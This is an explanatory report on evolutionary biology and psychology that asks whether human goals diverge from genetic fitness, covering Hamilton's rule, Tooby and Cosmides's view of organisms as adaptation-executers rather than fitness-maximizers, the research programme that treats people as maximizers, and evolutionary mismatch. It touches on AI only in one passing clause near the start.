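# Human goals that diverge from genetic fitness

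## Natural selection, fitness and what counts as a goal

Natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common, shaped the human mind. Yet hardly anyone sets out to spread their genes. People want food, warmth, sex, friends, status, interesting work and, often, children. Many use contraception, and many who could raise a large family have two children or fewer. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of selection, mostly describe organisms as running inherited mechanisms rather than maximizing their reproduction. Philosophers and psychologists have asked whether people are right to put their own aims ahead of spreading their genes, and writers on artificial intelligence treat the human case as a precedent for machines whose goals might depart from what their training rewarded. These discussions all depend on what "fitness"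 and "goal" mean, and with a careless definition of either, people can settle the question before looking at the evidence.

### How selection works

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the theory of natural selection to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a species differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). In Darwin's example, a wolf with unusually long legs runs faster, catches more prey, starves less often and so has more pups, which tend to have long legs too. After enough generations, long legs become normal.

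For a change to count as natural selection, the difference in design must cause the difference in reproduction. If lightning happens to kill more short-legged wolves than long-legged ones, long legs become more common even though leg length did not affect which wolves died. Biologists call this kind of change drift. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calls it seriously misleading to omit this causal requirement and equate selection with some individuals merely having more offspring than others.

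In the simplest case the arithmetic fits on one line. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give it for an asexual population. If a fraction p of the population carries a variant with relative fitness w, and the population's average relative fitness is w̄, then the expected fraction in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

Suppose 10% of the population carries the variant, and carriers leave on average 10% more surviving offspring than everyone else. Mean fitness w̄ is then 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01. The variant's share rises from 10% to about 10.9% in one generation, and to about 93% after fifty generations of the same advantage.

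These are averages, though, and a new variant starts out in a single individual, where luck matters a great deal. Smith and colleagues describe a classic result by the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane. Under simple assumptions, a mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of escaping early extinction, so a mutation that raises its carriers' expected offspring by 1% still disappears about 98% of the time.

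The successes accumulate as adaptations, which are inherited mechanisms, such as the eye and hunger, that exist because they helped ancestors reproduce in past environments. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, sort the products of evolution into adaptations, by-products of adaptations, and noise. They also point out that once a variant has spread to everybody, it no longer makes any difference between individuals, so someone who studies only which individuals currently reproduce more than others will miss most of what selection has built.

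### Fitness belongs to designs

The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Richard Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* for the London Review of Books, calls fitness a property of a genotype (a particular genetic constitution). It is roughly the number of offspring that individuals of that genotype can expect to produce in a given environment. Symons, following the biologist Alan Grafen, likewise applies the term to "a given design of animal". This technical sense differs from the everyday one, in which a fit person is healthy, and from looser evolutionary usage, in which a fit person has many children.

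The usual illustration is a thought experiment that the philosopher Michael Scriven published in 1959. Identical twins live in the same place. Lightning kills one, who is childless, and the other goes on to have several children. (In Scriven's original version, a bomb or a falling tree kills the twin.) It seems natural to say that the twins were equally fit and differed only in luck, in which case fitness can't be the same thing as the number of offspring an individual happens to have.

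Sober (2019), in *Fitness and the Twins*, accepts that conclusion but rejects the argument for it. Even twins standing side by side are in slightly different places, which may have changed their odds of being struck, so evolutionary theory doesn't require anyone to call them equally fit. Sober's better argument is that one life provides too little evidence to estimate an individual's fitness, just as one toss provides too little evidence to estimate a coin's bias. But if a thousand different coins are each tossed once, the proportion of heads is a good estimate of their average bias. Biologists can similarly estimate the fitness of a trait that thousands of individuals share.

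The fact that a particular woman has no children is almost no evidence about the fitness of the gene variants she carries. If carriers of a variant averaged 1.7 children and non-carriers averaged 1.9, that would be preliminary evidence that the variant reduces fitness.

It is only a start because the first generation can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a bird that hatches so many chicks that none can survive on an equal share of the food, while a smaller brood would have survived. Variability matters as well. A type that leaves two offspring every year and a type that alternates between one and three both average two, but after two years the steady type has 2 × 2 = 4 descendants and the fluctuating type has 1 × 3 = 3, and the gap keeps compounding. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single number captures everything biologists use "fitness"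 for. Modelers typically assign short-term survival and reproduction to genotypes, then use these to work out what happens to genetic lineages in the long run.

In this report, fitness means the expected reproductive success of a heritable design or gene variant relative to its rivals, measured beyond the first generation where that changes the result. Philosophers still disagree about whether individuals have fitnesses at all, but the dispute matters little here because both sides distinguish fitness from the number of children a person actually has.

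### Helping relatives

Worker ants are sterile and spend their lives tending the queen and her brood. Their fitness would be zero if it were measured only by their own offspring, yet ants are abundant.

William Hamilton worked out the solution in 1964. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread, because relatives have a better than average chance of carrying copies of the same gene. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

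rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative (both in expected offspring), and r is their relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene by descent from a common ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives r as 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins.

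Suppose a gene leads a woman to forgo one child of her own (c = 1) and help her sister raise three children who would otherwise have died (b = 3). Then rb = 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than c, so selection favours the gene. If her help adds only one child to her sister's family, rb is 0.5 and selection works against the gene. Help given to a cousin would have to add more than eight children for selection to favour the gene.

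Hamilton called the expanded quantity inclusive fitness. It counts an individual's own offspring plus the individual's effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Nieces and nephews who would have grown up just as well without their aunt don't add to her inclusive fitness. Animals can favor kin without calculating relatedness. If an animal's kin live nearby, it will mostly help kin by helping whoever is nearby. Cuckoos exploit birds that feed whatever chick is in the nest. The proof of Hamilton's rule rests on some non-trivial assumptions, and Hamilton later stressed that the statistical association between helper and recipient is what matters, with kinship as its most common source.

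Reasoning like Hamilton's focuses on the gene instead of the animal, and Dawkins introduced terms for the two. A replicator is anything that gets copied, typically a gene, and a vehicle is the organism that carries the replicator and acts in the world. *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a herd of deer, in which the individual deer are vehicles and the genes that make some of them swifter are replicators. The psychologist Keith Stanovich put Dawkins's terms at the centre of an argument about human rationality.

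### Why people eat lunch

People eat lunch because of metabolism, cravings, the smell of bread and office habits. They also eat lunch because ancestors who felt no urge to eat when they were short of energy left fewer descendants than those who did. The biologist Ernst Mayr called the first kind of cause *proximate* and the second *ultimate*. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, an article on why people give up exercising, similarly applies the distinction to unhealthy eating. "Evolutionary" is a safer word than "ultimate", which makes the ancestral explanation sound like the eater's real, hidden purpose.

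A proximate goal is something a mind represents and pursues. When a person is hungry, that goal is food, not reproductive success. A man who has had a vasectomy and has no living relatives still gets hungry at noon, and learning that his lunch will not affect any gene's frequency would not reduce his appetite. If he wanted reproductive success and ate only as a means to it, this information should matter to him.

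Wanting children is also a proximate goal. It is more closely tied to fitness than wanting lunch is, but a couple who long for a baby usually want the baby rather than the spread of their genes, so adopting one may satisfy them completely.

According to Tooby and Cosmides, a mechanism literally has a goal if it represents a state of the world and regulates behaviour, through feedback, until that state comes about. Some psychological mechanisms do this, and hunger is plausibly one of them. Natural selection also involves feedback, since a design's effects on reproduction change how common the design is, but no representation of high fitness guides the process. Fitness is a selection criterion, meaning a measure by which a process keeps some variants and discards others, whether or not the resulting organisms represent it.

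### "Evolution wants"

A sentence like "evolution wants us to have children" is shorthand. It means that gene variants became common when they led our ancestors to leave more descendants than their rivals, and that living people inherited those variants.

Describing genes as if they had goals is acceptable shorthand. Tooby and Cosmides note that physicists tell each other that a muon wants to decay. Maynard Smith recalls hearing a distinguished biologist argue passionately that genes are not selfish because they have no self-awareness, and admits he could find no reply. He had never thought genes were self-aware, and he intended to keep asking what he would do if he were a gene because the question helps with evolutionary problems.

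Tooby and Cosmides call it a seductive error to reason from the metaphor that, because selection accumulates designs that promote fitness, fitness is evolution's goal and therefore the organism's. On that reasoning, people must be striving for fitness somehow, perhaps unconsciously. Tooby and Cosmides say this confuses the process that built the mechanisms with the mechanisms themselves. Even the first step of the argument is open to question. Grafen and others have argued that selection tends to maximize inclusive fitness, but Smith and colleagues expressly decline to claim that it maximizes fitness in any sense of the word. Tooby and Cosmides also observe that different sets of genes in one body can be passed on in different ways, so no single course of action need be best for all of them.

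Natural selection also has no foresight. An organism's genes are set at conception as a result of selection in earlier generations, which could not be influenced by what the organism would later encounter. Selection happening now will shape the adaptations of later generations, but it did not shape ours, so the current effects of hunger on reproduction, good or bad, cannot explain why people today feel hunger.

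### Three meanings of "diverging from fitness"

When someone says that human goals diverge from fitness, the claim could be any of these:

- **(a)** Fitness is not the goal the mind represents.
- **(b)** The behaviour lowers fitness in present conditions.
- **(c)** The person knows that the behaviour lowers fitness, and endorses it anyway.

Sense (a) is a claim about psychology, so the evidence for it, such as the vasectomy case, concerns what people represent and what would change their minds. The claim implies nothing about reproductive results. For example, a forager who eats because she is hungry, and who raises a large and healthy family partly because she eats well, diverges from fitness only in sense (a).

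Sense (b) is a claim about reproductive consequences, so supporting it requires comparing ways of behaving, ideally over more than one generation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* offers some candidates, including using contraceptives, eating too much fatty food, and not donating sperm or eggs. Symons gives another, from the anthropologist Robert Bailey's work among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals, with devastating effects on their health. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two, and walk back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily ended up poorer, and poorer men had fewer chances of marrying. This is decent circumstantial evidence for (b), although it concerns wealth and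 marriage rather than numbers of descendants. It is not evidence for (a), because a man who wanted descendants above everything else could still become addicted or misjudge what smoking does to him.

It is not evidence for (c) either, because the smoker would have to understand that smoking reduces his genetic fitness and, on reflection, still endorse the habit. This rules out smokers who wish they could stop and those who have never heard of genes.

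Sense (c) implies (b), because a person can only know what is true. But evidence that someone is convinced and content does not establish (b). Suppose a childless woman cheerfully says that not having children has reduced her genetic fitness. If she would otherwise have had one child, and her help instead enabled her sister to raise three who would have died without it, then by Hamilton's rule she is mistaken. Even if she is right, her cheerfulness doesn't show that reproduction was never among her goals. She may have sincerely wanted descendants but wanted something else more.

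## Organisms as executors of adaptations, not maximizers of fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". This is the best-known statement of the view that fitness is not the goal a mind represents. An adaptation-executor runs inherited mechanisms, whatever effect they now have on its fitness. A fitness-maximizer chooses, or behaves as if it chose, whatever most increases its fitness in present conditions. The two often behave the same way (a hungry forager eats on either account), which is partly why evolutionary researchers could argue for years about which one describes people.

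### From past selection to present behaviour

Tooby and Cosmides describe four steps that produce behaviour. First, over many generations, selection spreads variants that help their bearers or their bearers' kin reproduce, until those variants are standard in the species. Second, each individual inherits the variants, and as it develops they build mechanisms such as taste, hunger, fear and a capacity to learn language. Third, these mechanisms take in information about the individual's body and surroundings. Fourth, they turn that information into behaviour.

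Natural selection shaped the mechanisms that produce a woman's behaviour, but it does not adjust what she does at breakfast to suit her circumstances. If her behaviour happens to be good for her fitness, that is because mechanisms that worked for her ancestors still work for her.

Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, compare behaviour with digestion. Selection shaped teeth, saliva, stomachs and intestines, and digestion is what happens when they work. Similarly, behaviour is what happens when a brain processes information. Their simplest example is the newborn herring gull, which pecks at a red dot on its parent's beak, prompting the parent to regurgitate food. The chick needs no concept of food or survival to do this.

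Most problems require more complex mechanisms. An animal can help its relatives in line with Hamilton's rule only if it has some way to identify relatives, distinguish close ones from distant ones, and estimate how much helping would reduce its own reproduction and increase theirs. Species can recognize kin in different ways. One animal might treat its early companions as kin, while another might compare other animals' features with its own. Cosmides and Tooby expect such mechanisms to work best in situations that were common, recurred over a long stretch of evolution, and made a large difference to reproduction. They expect no special competence in rare situations that mattered little.

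An inherited mechanism can also produce different behaviour in different individuals. A cleaner fish usually starts life as a female and becomes male if it grows to be the largest fish in its group. Tooby and Cosmides identify the adaptation as the conditional rule (change sex if you are the largest, otherwise stay female) rather than either sex. Two genetically identical fish can differ in sex just because one has bigger neighbours. So flexible behaviour alone doesn't show that an organism is working out what is best for its fitness. It may be following a fixed rule whose cue used to indicate what was best.

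In *The Adapted Mind*, a 1995 review of the book that contains the 1992 chapter, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that selection can sometimes act on behaviour itself. Some bees keep hygienic nests and some of their close relatives do not, so nest hygiene seems able to evolve while the rest of the bee stays the same. This is hardly a counterexample to the four steps, since a hygienic bee still needs something in its nervous system that makes it clean. Sterelny agrees that human behaviour is different. Almost anything a person does depends on perception, a history of learning and many interacting mechanisms, so a behaviour such as xenophobia is unlikely to have its own evolutionary history. Having two lungs probably doesn't have one either, since it seems to result from the general symmetry of the human body.

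### Susan's eggs

Tooby and Cosmides use the example of Susan, who puts salt on her eggs, to show how differently the two views direct research. A researcher who sees Susan as a fitness-maximizer will ask how salting her eggs increases her fitness. An adaptationist will ask what mechanisms for liking salt humans evolved, if any, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the long period before farming in which most human evolution took place.

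The maximizer question assumes that salting the eggs increases Susan's fitness. If she already eats plenty of salt and has high blood pressure, the salt may do nothing for her fitness or may slightly reduce it, and the researcher must either report a puzzle or look for a hidden benefit. The adaptationist question has an answer regardless of how the salt affects Susan now. Researchers can investigate it by, for example, finding out whether people crave salt more when their bodies run short of it, but not by counting Susan's children.

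Tooby and Cosmides call the maximizer approach "fitness-teleology" (teleology explains a thing by the end it serves). They think it confuses selection with the minds that selection built, the error described in the last section. In their 1990 paper, they list vocabulary that encourages this confusion: "fitness striving", "the pursuit of fitness", fitness "interests" and fitness-promoting "strategies". Anyone who takes these phrases literally attributes to Susan an aim that nobody has shown she has. They argue that explanations based on goals come more easily to people than explanations based on mechanisms, because people have conscious access to their own planning and understand each other in terms of plans.

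Taken to its logical conclusion, the maximizing view starts to resemble Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's pre-Darwinian theory, in which animals change during their lives by striving to meet their needs. If organisms did whatever fitness required at each moment, they would only have to inherit one trait, a disposition to maximize fitness, and their ancestors' living conditions would explain nothing about them. Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that no one would endorse the view in that form, but they think some of their colleagues' predictions presuppose it.

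### Could a mind contain the goal "maximize your fitness"?

It would be one thing to say that people happen not to have fitness as a goal. Tooby and Cosmides go further, and say that goals like "maximize your fitness" or "have as many offspring as possible" are probably impossible to build into any computational system. Symons agrees. The argument, which they spread over several papers, has four premises:

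1. What promotes fitness is different in different domains, such as eating, mating and hiding.
2. An organism has to act on cues that it can detect, and what a cue indicates can change with the environment.
3. The effect of an act on fitness appears long afterwards, often generations later, and only in comparison with the alternatives.
4. Genes in one body can have different interests, so there may be no single quantity for the organism to maximize.

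On the first premise, Symons borrows an analogy from Paul Turke, his opponent in this debate. An organism whose only rule was to maximize its fitness would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win". Good food, a good mate and a good hiding place have almost nothing in common, except that each helped people's ancestors to leave descendants, and no one can see or smell whether something promotes fitness. So the organism would need many more rules, about what to eat and whom to avoid. Trial and error is a poor way to learn these rules, because nearly everything an animal could do with its muscles in the next minute is useless or fatal.

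That seems right, but it doesn't show that each domain needs its own evolved mechanism, which Tooby and Cosmides also believe in many cases. As Sterelny points out, good cricketers and good rugby players have different qualities, but nobody thinks that people evolved separate devices for judging them. A person could be an adaptation-executor even if some of the adaptations were very general, such as a tendency to do what one's parents do. Resolving the dispute over how specialized the mind is therefore wouldn't settle whether people execute adaptations or maximize fitness.

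The second premise is that any cue can mislead in some environment. Suppose sweet plants are nourishing in one valley and poisonous in the next. The rule "eat what tastes sweet" works in the first valley and kills in the second. An animal might use another cue to tell the valleys apart, but that cue could mislead somewhere else, and so on. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that a rule for all possible environments couldn't rely on any cue, so it would have no information and its decisions would be random. The conclusion follows, but it only rules out a mind that would succeed in every possible environment, and their opponents' claims don't require one. The biologist Austin Hughes had written that people can find the best strategy for their social surroundings "with reasonable certainty". Turke thought human consciousness was general enough to keep modern behaviour adaptive, though not perfectly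 general.

For the third premise, Tooby and Cosmides imagine a six-month-old baby whose body devotes 12% of its metabolic activity to immune function instead of 14%. This might affect how she reproduces at 42, but she has no way of knowing that. Even waiting to see wouldn't be enough, because fitness is comparative and she would also have to know how her life would have gone at 14%. Selection, however, favors the designs that reproduce better across huge numbers of lives, and the baby inherits the result. Learning can help with consequences that arrive quickly, such as a stomach ache, but even then something inherited has to make stomach aches count as bad.

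Mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, illustrate the fourth premise most clearly. They contain a few genes of their own, which people inherit only from their mothers. Suppose a woman can raise either two daughters or three sons, all with equally good prospects. Each gene copy in her cell nuclei has a one-half chance of reaching each child, so it leaves 1.5 copies on average if she has the sons and only 1 if she has the daughters. Her mitochondrial genes do better with the daughters, because sons will not pass them on, so neither choice is best for all her genes. The fourth premise is probably the weakest, because the great majority of human genes are on ordinary chromosomes that pass to sons and daughters alike, and a mind that maximized the fitness of those genes would be close enough to a fitness-maximizer for most purposes.

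An obvious objection to this argument is that evolution could have made people want grandchildren as urgently as they want food. People can adopt the goal of having many grandchildren, and pursue it by trying to have a large family and persuading their children to do the same. They pursue other distant goals when they plant oaks or save for retirement. Grandchildren are also easy to count, and a forager who lived to fifty could see hers.

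The four premises allow for this, but they rule out a mind that relies on such a desire alone. A woman who wants grandchildren has to know what is safe to eat and whom to trust, and she can't wait two generations to find out, so she needs hunger, disgust and fear anyway. If she also has sexual desire, a strong attachment to babies and no reliable contraception, wanting grandchildren might hardly change how many she has. In that case selection would have favoured the extra desire only weakly. This is a guess about ancestral conditions, and someone could reasonably guess differently.

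Even wanting many grandchildren would not amount to wanting fitness. That desire leaves out the nieces and nephews whom Hamilton's rule includes, and an adopted grandchild might satisfy it. It would be another proximate goal, although one unusually close to reproduction.

The phrase "impossible to instantiate" seems too strong if it means that no mind could aim for fitness. It is much more plausible if it means that no mind could take fitness as its only instruction and work out everything else from there. Whether people have a strong desire for descendants alongside their other desires is an empirical question. Tooby and Cosmides offer one piece of evidence that they don't. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged more than ten children per family for years, using methods available to everybody, but this drew very little interest and no noticeable imitation.

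### The case for treating people as maximizers

From the 1970s, anthropologists and biologists including Richard Alexander, William Irons, Laura Betzig, Paul Turke and Robin Dunbar studied people much as behavioural ecologists study other animals, by asking how behaviour helps an animal survive and reproduce in the conditions where it lives. Tooby and Cosmides call this the adaptiveness (or correspondence) programme, in contrast to their own adaptationist programme. They admit that almost everyone in the field uses ideas from both.

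The programme starts from the fact that people hunt, marry, fight and share differently in different circumstances, often in ways that make reproductive sense. Dunbar proposed that the variety of social systems within a species comes from a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different surroundings. Alexander was more guarded. In a passage that Symons quotes, he grants that culture obviously does not track the interests of the genes precisely, but says that historically it has done so "much more closely than we might have imagined".

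Several studies support this. Irons found that richer men had more surviving children among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran, and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found the same among the Kipsigis of Kenya. Turke and Betzig reported a similar link between status and reproduction on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk. Napoleon Chagnon found that Yanomamö men in the Amazon who had killed someone had more children, on average, than men of the same age who had not. John and Stamati Crook argued from reproductive records that Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, promotes fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans have faced.

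The view that people pursue wealth and rank for arbitrary cultural reasons gives no particular reason to expect the pattern in wealth and children. (A later section covers rich industrial societies, which are a separate case.) Tooby and Cosmides say that field studies like these provide important data, and even that "fitness-strivers" may describe people better than some non-Darwinian terms, such as "ascribed role implementers".

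Researchers in this tradition have a reason for usually leaving out psychological mechanisms. Suppose a bird eats berries from scattered bushes. A fresh bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 6, 4, 2 and 1 as the easy ones run out, and flying to the next bush takes three minutes. How long should the bird stay at each bush?

| Minutes at the bush | Berries eaten | Minutes including the flight | Berries per minute |
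|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 22 | 7 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 23 | 8 | 2.88 |

The bird should leave after three minutes, because the fourth minute would yield only 2 berries, less than the 3.33 per minute it can average overall. According to the marginal value theorem, any forager should leave when its rate of gain falls to the average for the environment, and real foragers approximately do. Deriving the theorem requires no knowledge of the bird's internal mechanisms. If selection has had enough time and variation to work with, some mechanism will probably bring the bird close to the best policy, and a researcher can predict its behaviour from the payoffs.

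The biologist Alan Grafen called a related assumption about genetics the "phenotypic gambit." The researcher proceeds as if each strategy had its own gene and bred true, and hopes that the real genetics won't make the prediction wrong. This is a gambit because it can fail, and leaving out the psychology carries a similar risk.

Grafen also tried to give a mathematical basis to talk of organisms as maximizers. Population genetics has equations for changes in gene frequencies, and optimization theory describes an agent with a set of options and a quantity to maximize. Grafen proved, under certain assumptions, that the two correspond. If every organism in a population already does what the ideal agent would do, selection has nothing to improve. If some come closer to the ideal than others, their genes tend to spread. This gives biologists some justification for reasoning as if an organism were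 an agent maximizing its inclusive fitness. But the agent is a way of working out which design selection would favour. The proof doesn't show that any organism represents fitness, or that a design will continue to do well once the payoffs change.

Dunbar was willing to leave out mechanisms almost entirely. He thought sociobiology should study how behaviour affects gene propagation, and he criticized colleagues who looked for universal human traits, which he suspected numbered fewer than ten. Betzig belonged to the same programme but complained that he had left the history out of natural history.

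Turke, following Alexander, proposed that consciousness evolved to cope with the novelty that culture keeps producing. By letting people imagine the possible results of different actions, it could help them find adaptive behaviour in situations that none of their ancestors had faced. Tooby and Cosmides agree that people evolved a capacity to plan. However, a planner needs goals, and since people can't observe how an act will affect their fitness when they decide, those goals have to refer to things they can detect, such as a full stomach or sexual satisfaction. People pursue these with great ingenuity whether or not they still lead to descendants.

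### Smokers, trucks and fevers

Symons uses the Efe smokers from the last section to test how each programme handles awkward behaviour. Researchers in the adaptiveness programme, who expect behaviour to be adaptive, would welcome the link between an Efe man's wealth and his chances of marrying, but not a habit that costs him wealth. According to Symons, they typically respond to such cases by looking for reasons why the behaviour might be less harmful than it looks. Adaptationists had no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive, so they can treat it as a natural experiment. They can isolate the active substances, find out what these do to brain chemistry, and so learn about the mechanisms they act on.

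Alexander could probably accept this. The drugs are recent and affect the brain directly, and the claim that culture tracks genetic interests surprisingly well allows for some exceptions. It is harder to defend Hughes's claim that people can work out which behaviour maximizes their fitness and adopt it.

Symons has a stronger argument, I think it is fair to say, about the programme's successes.

 

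People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks presumably leave more descendants than people who do not, but counting those descendants would not show how the eyes and muscles make stepping aside possible. Such counts can also mislead. Even if fever helps the body fight infection, people with the highest fevers may have fewer children than people without fevers, because they had the worst infections.

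Symons makes the same complaint about Chagnon's research on the Yanomamö. The correlation between killing and having children is compatible with nearly any psychology, including a taste for violence, a desire for the esteem of one's neighbours, or a habit of copying successful men. Chagnon assumed that people strive for whatever their culture values. If killers had turned out to have no more children than other men, he would hardly have concluded that people do not care about esteem.

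Tooby and Cosmides compare such findings with the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic. The match was worth noticing, but it needed an explanation, which turned out to be the movement of continents. Similarly, if present behaviour matches what fitness requires too closely to be coincidence, some adaptation is producing the match, and the researcher's job is to describe it. To follow the marginal value theorem, for example, the foraging bird needs some estimate of how rich the other bushes are and how far away they are. Asking how it gets that estimate leads to mechanisms that are not part of the theorem.

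Population growth does not show that people maximize fitness either. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before 1990, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that better food production and public health could account for all of that growth. Those two improvements could hide poor reproductive results from most other mechanisms.

### A chess program also executes instructions

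A critic can accept all this about mechanisms and still think the contrast between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness is false. A chess program works by executing instructions, but its pursuit of a win explains why it makes the moves it does. Similarly, the critic might argue, people could maximize fitness by executing adaptations.

An organism could in principle be both an executor of adaptations and a maximizer of fitness. The two descriptions are compatible, but that doesn't mean both are true of every system. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through a huge number of possible continuations. It treated checkmate as the best result and judged other positions by features such as which pieces were left. The program therefore represented winning itself, as well as rough guides to winning.

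Now suppose the players switch to a variant in which the first to lose all their pieces wins. If a programmer changed only the program's definition of a win, the program would give its pieces away whenever its search reached the end of the game. Earlier in the game, it would keep protecting its queen until somebody changed the piece values too. On Tooby and Cosmides's view, people have something like the piece values but nothing like the goal of checkmate. Hunger, lust and love of children were associated with reproductive success in the past, but people have no separate goal of reproductive success that would correct these motives when that association ends.

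A man who has had a vasectomy knows that sex will not give him children, but he still wants it. This is a problem for the view that organisms maximize *expected* fitness and that the Efe smoker's expectations are simply out of date, because expectations normally change with information. If the man still counts as "expecting" children, the word only means that such behaviour used to lead to children, and maximizing expected fitness is then the same thing as executing adaptations. Symons finds a similar emptiness in the claim that people must have a maximizing mechanism because their behaviour is so adaptive, which only says that something in people makes their behaviour as adaptive as it is.

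The critic is right that an explanation of why people like salt at all has to mention fitness, and Grafen's imaginary agent may help to find that explanation. But it is a mistake to use it to predict how much salt Susan will use when salt is cheap.

### What evidence could separate the two views

Both views predict much the same behaviour where present conditions resemble past ones, so the link between wealth and children among the Kipsigis isn't evidence for one over the other. If nobody uses contraception, a man who wants cattle, wives and respect will tend to have more children than his poorer neighbours, and so will a man who wants descendants.

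The predictions differ when a cue no longer goes with its old consequence. An executor keeps responding to the cue, while a maximizer that has had a chance to learn about the change responds to the consequence. Finding the cue can take careful experiments. Rats, for example, will eat an unfamiliar food if they have smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not if they have smelled it elsewhere on the rat's body. Researchers can also study how people respond when they know the facts. Israelis who grew up together in a kibbutz nursery tend to feel no sexual interest in each other even though they know they are unrelated, which favours the executor view. If well-informed people reliably switched to whatever left the most descendants, in many areas of life and in situations with no ancestral counterpart, that would be strong evidence for the maximizer view.

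Behaviour is only adaptive compared with some alternative. Turke suggested comparing it with the "feasible" alternatives, but conceded that it is hard to imagine all the constraints on a strategy, and so to know whether it would do better. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance the alternatives and whether to count children, grandchildren or other kin. Otherwise, researchers can always explain a failure by adding another constraint.

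Adaptationists need the same discipline, since Sterelny finds casual speculation about harms and benefits in their work too. One chapter of the 1992 book explains pregnancy sickness as a way of protecting the embryo from toxins in food, but doesn't seriously address how much weeks of restricted eating would have harmed a forager.

Alexander and Turke raise the further difficulty, which Sterelny endorses, that unfamiliar surroundings can disrupt the development of a mechanism as well as its results. Tooby and Cosmides say that a child raised in isolation who never learns to speak still has the same language-acquisition device as everyone else. Sterelny sees no reason to believe that, since we know only that the child has normal genes. The executor thesis survives, because the child is still executing whatever mechanisms did develop. But it becomes riskier to infer what selection designed from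 what people do in a modern city.

The two sides agree more about psychology than their slogans suggest. Irons, whose work on the Yomut helped to establish the adaptiveness programme, wrote that evolution has produced "a conscious striving for intermediate goals", such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. People with such goals would be much more flexible about means than about ends. In a strange city, they could quickly work out how to get food, sex and respect, which would look a lot like maximizing fitness. But they would still want those things if getting them no longer led to children.

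## Evolutionary mismatch between old mechanisms and new surroundings

Inherited motives that worked well enough for our ancestors can stop helping people reproduce, or start doing harm, when surroundings change. Researchers call this evolutionary mismatch. The idea is easy to misuse because people can blame almost any misery of modern life on our descent from foragers. Anyone making a serious claim of mismatch has to identify a mechanism, the past conditions that shaped it, and how present conditions differ.

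### The environment of evolutionary adaptedness

Tooby and Cosmides define the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as a statistical composite of the ancestral conditions that affected how well a particular adaptation worked. They weight each condition by how often ancestors met it and how much difference it made to their reproduction. They insist that the EEA is not a place, a habitat or a period, although popular accounts often set human evolution on an African savannah at some point in the Pleistocene.

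In a hypothetical ancestral environment, rain falls on half of all days but doesn't affect which foods are safe to eat, while a poisonous berry ripens for one week a year and kills one child in fifty. The berry has a large weight in the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) of the mechanism that makes people spit out bitter food, and the rain has none, even though it is far more common.

The composite can be very detailed. Tooby and Cosmides imagine kangaroo rats that are 17.6% more likely to fall prey to shrikes under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, but only during the 60 days after the winter solstice and only if they range as widely as adult males do. If that pattern lasted long enough, selection could produce a wariness of bright winter nights.

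Each adaptation has its own EEA, which covers the period when the design was changing and the period when selection maintained it. The human eye and language therefore have different EEAs. "The human EEA" is shorthand for the conditions in which most human adaptations took their present form, and Tooby and Cosmides used "Pleistocene" in that sense.

Paul Turke complained that the concept turned the past into a "featureless monolith". That is a fair criticism of the savannah story, but a composite can describe a varied past, just as an average can describe a year of changeable weather. The human past was varied. In *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, Longman and Shaw (2025) place early human relatives in woodland, forest, riverbank and grassland, and later *Homo sapiens* everywhere from deserts to tropical rainforest.

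### Beetles and beer bottles

Mismatch occurs when a mechanism keeps responding to a cue that was once correlated with something important for fitness, even though a change in the surroundings has ended that correlation.

In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw such a mismatch in a jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes males flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Two of them landed on a discarded beer bottle and tried to mate with it. Gwynne and Rentz then laid four bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), beetles had come to two of the bottles within half an hour. The researchers saw six males mount bottles, and none left until someone removed it. One stayed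 on while ants bit its genitals.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps trigger the males' sexual behaviour. For most of the species' history, a big, shiny, brown, dimpled object on the ground was presumably a female, so males needed no better way to recognise one until people started leaving bottles there.

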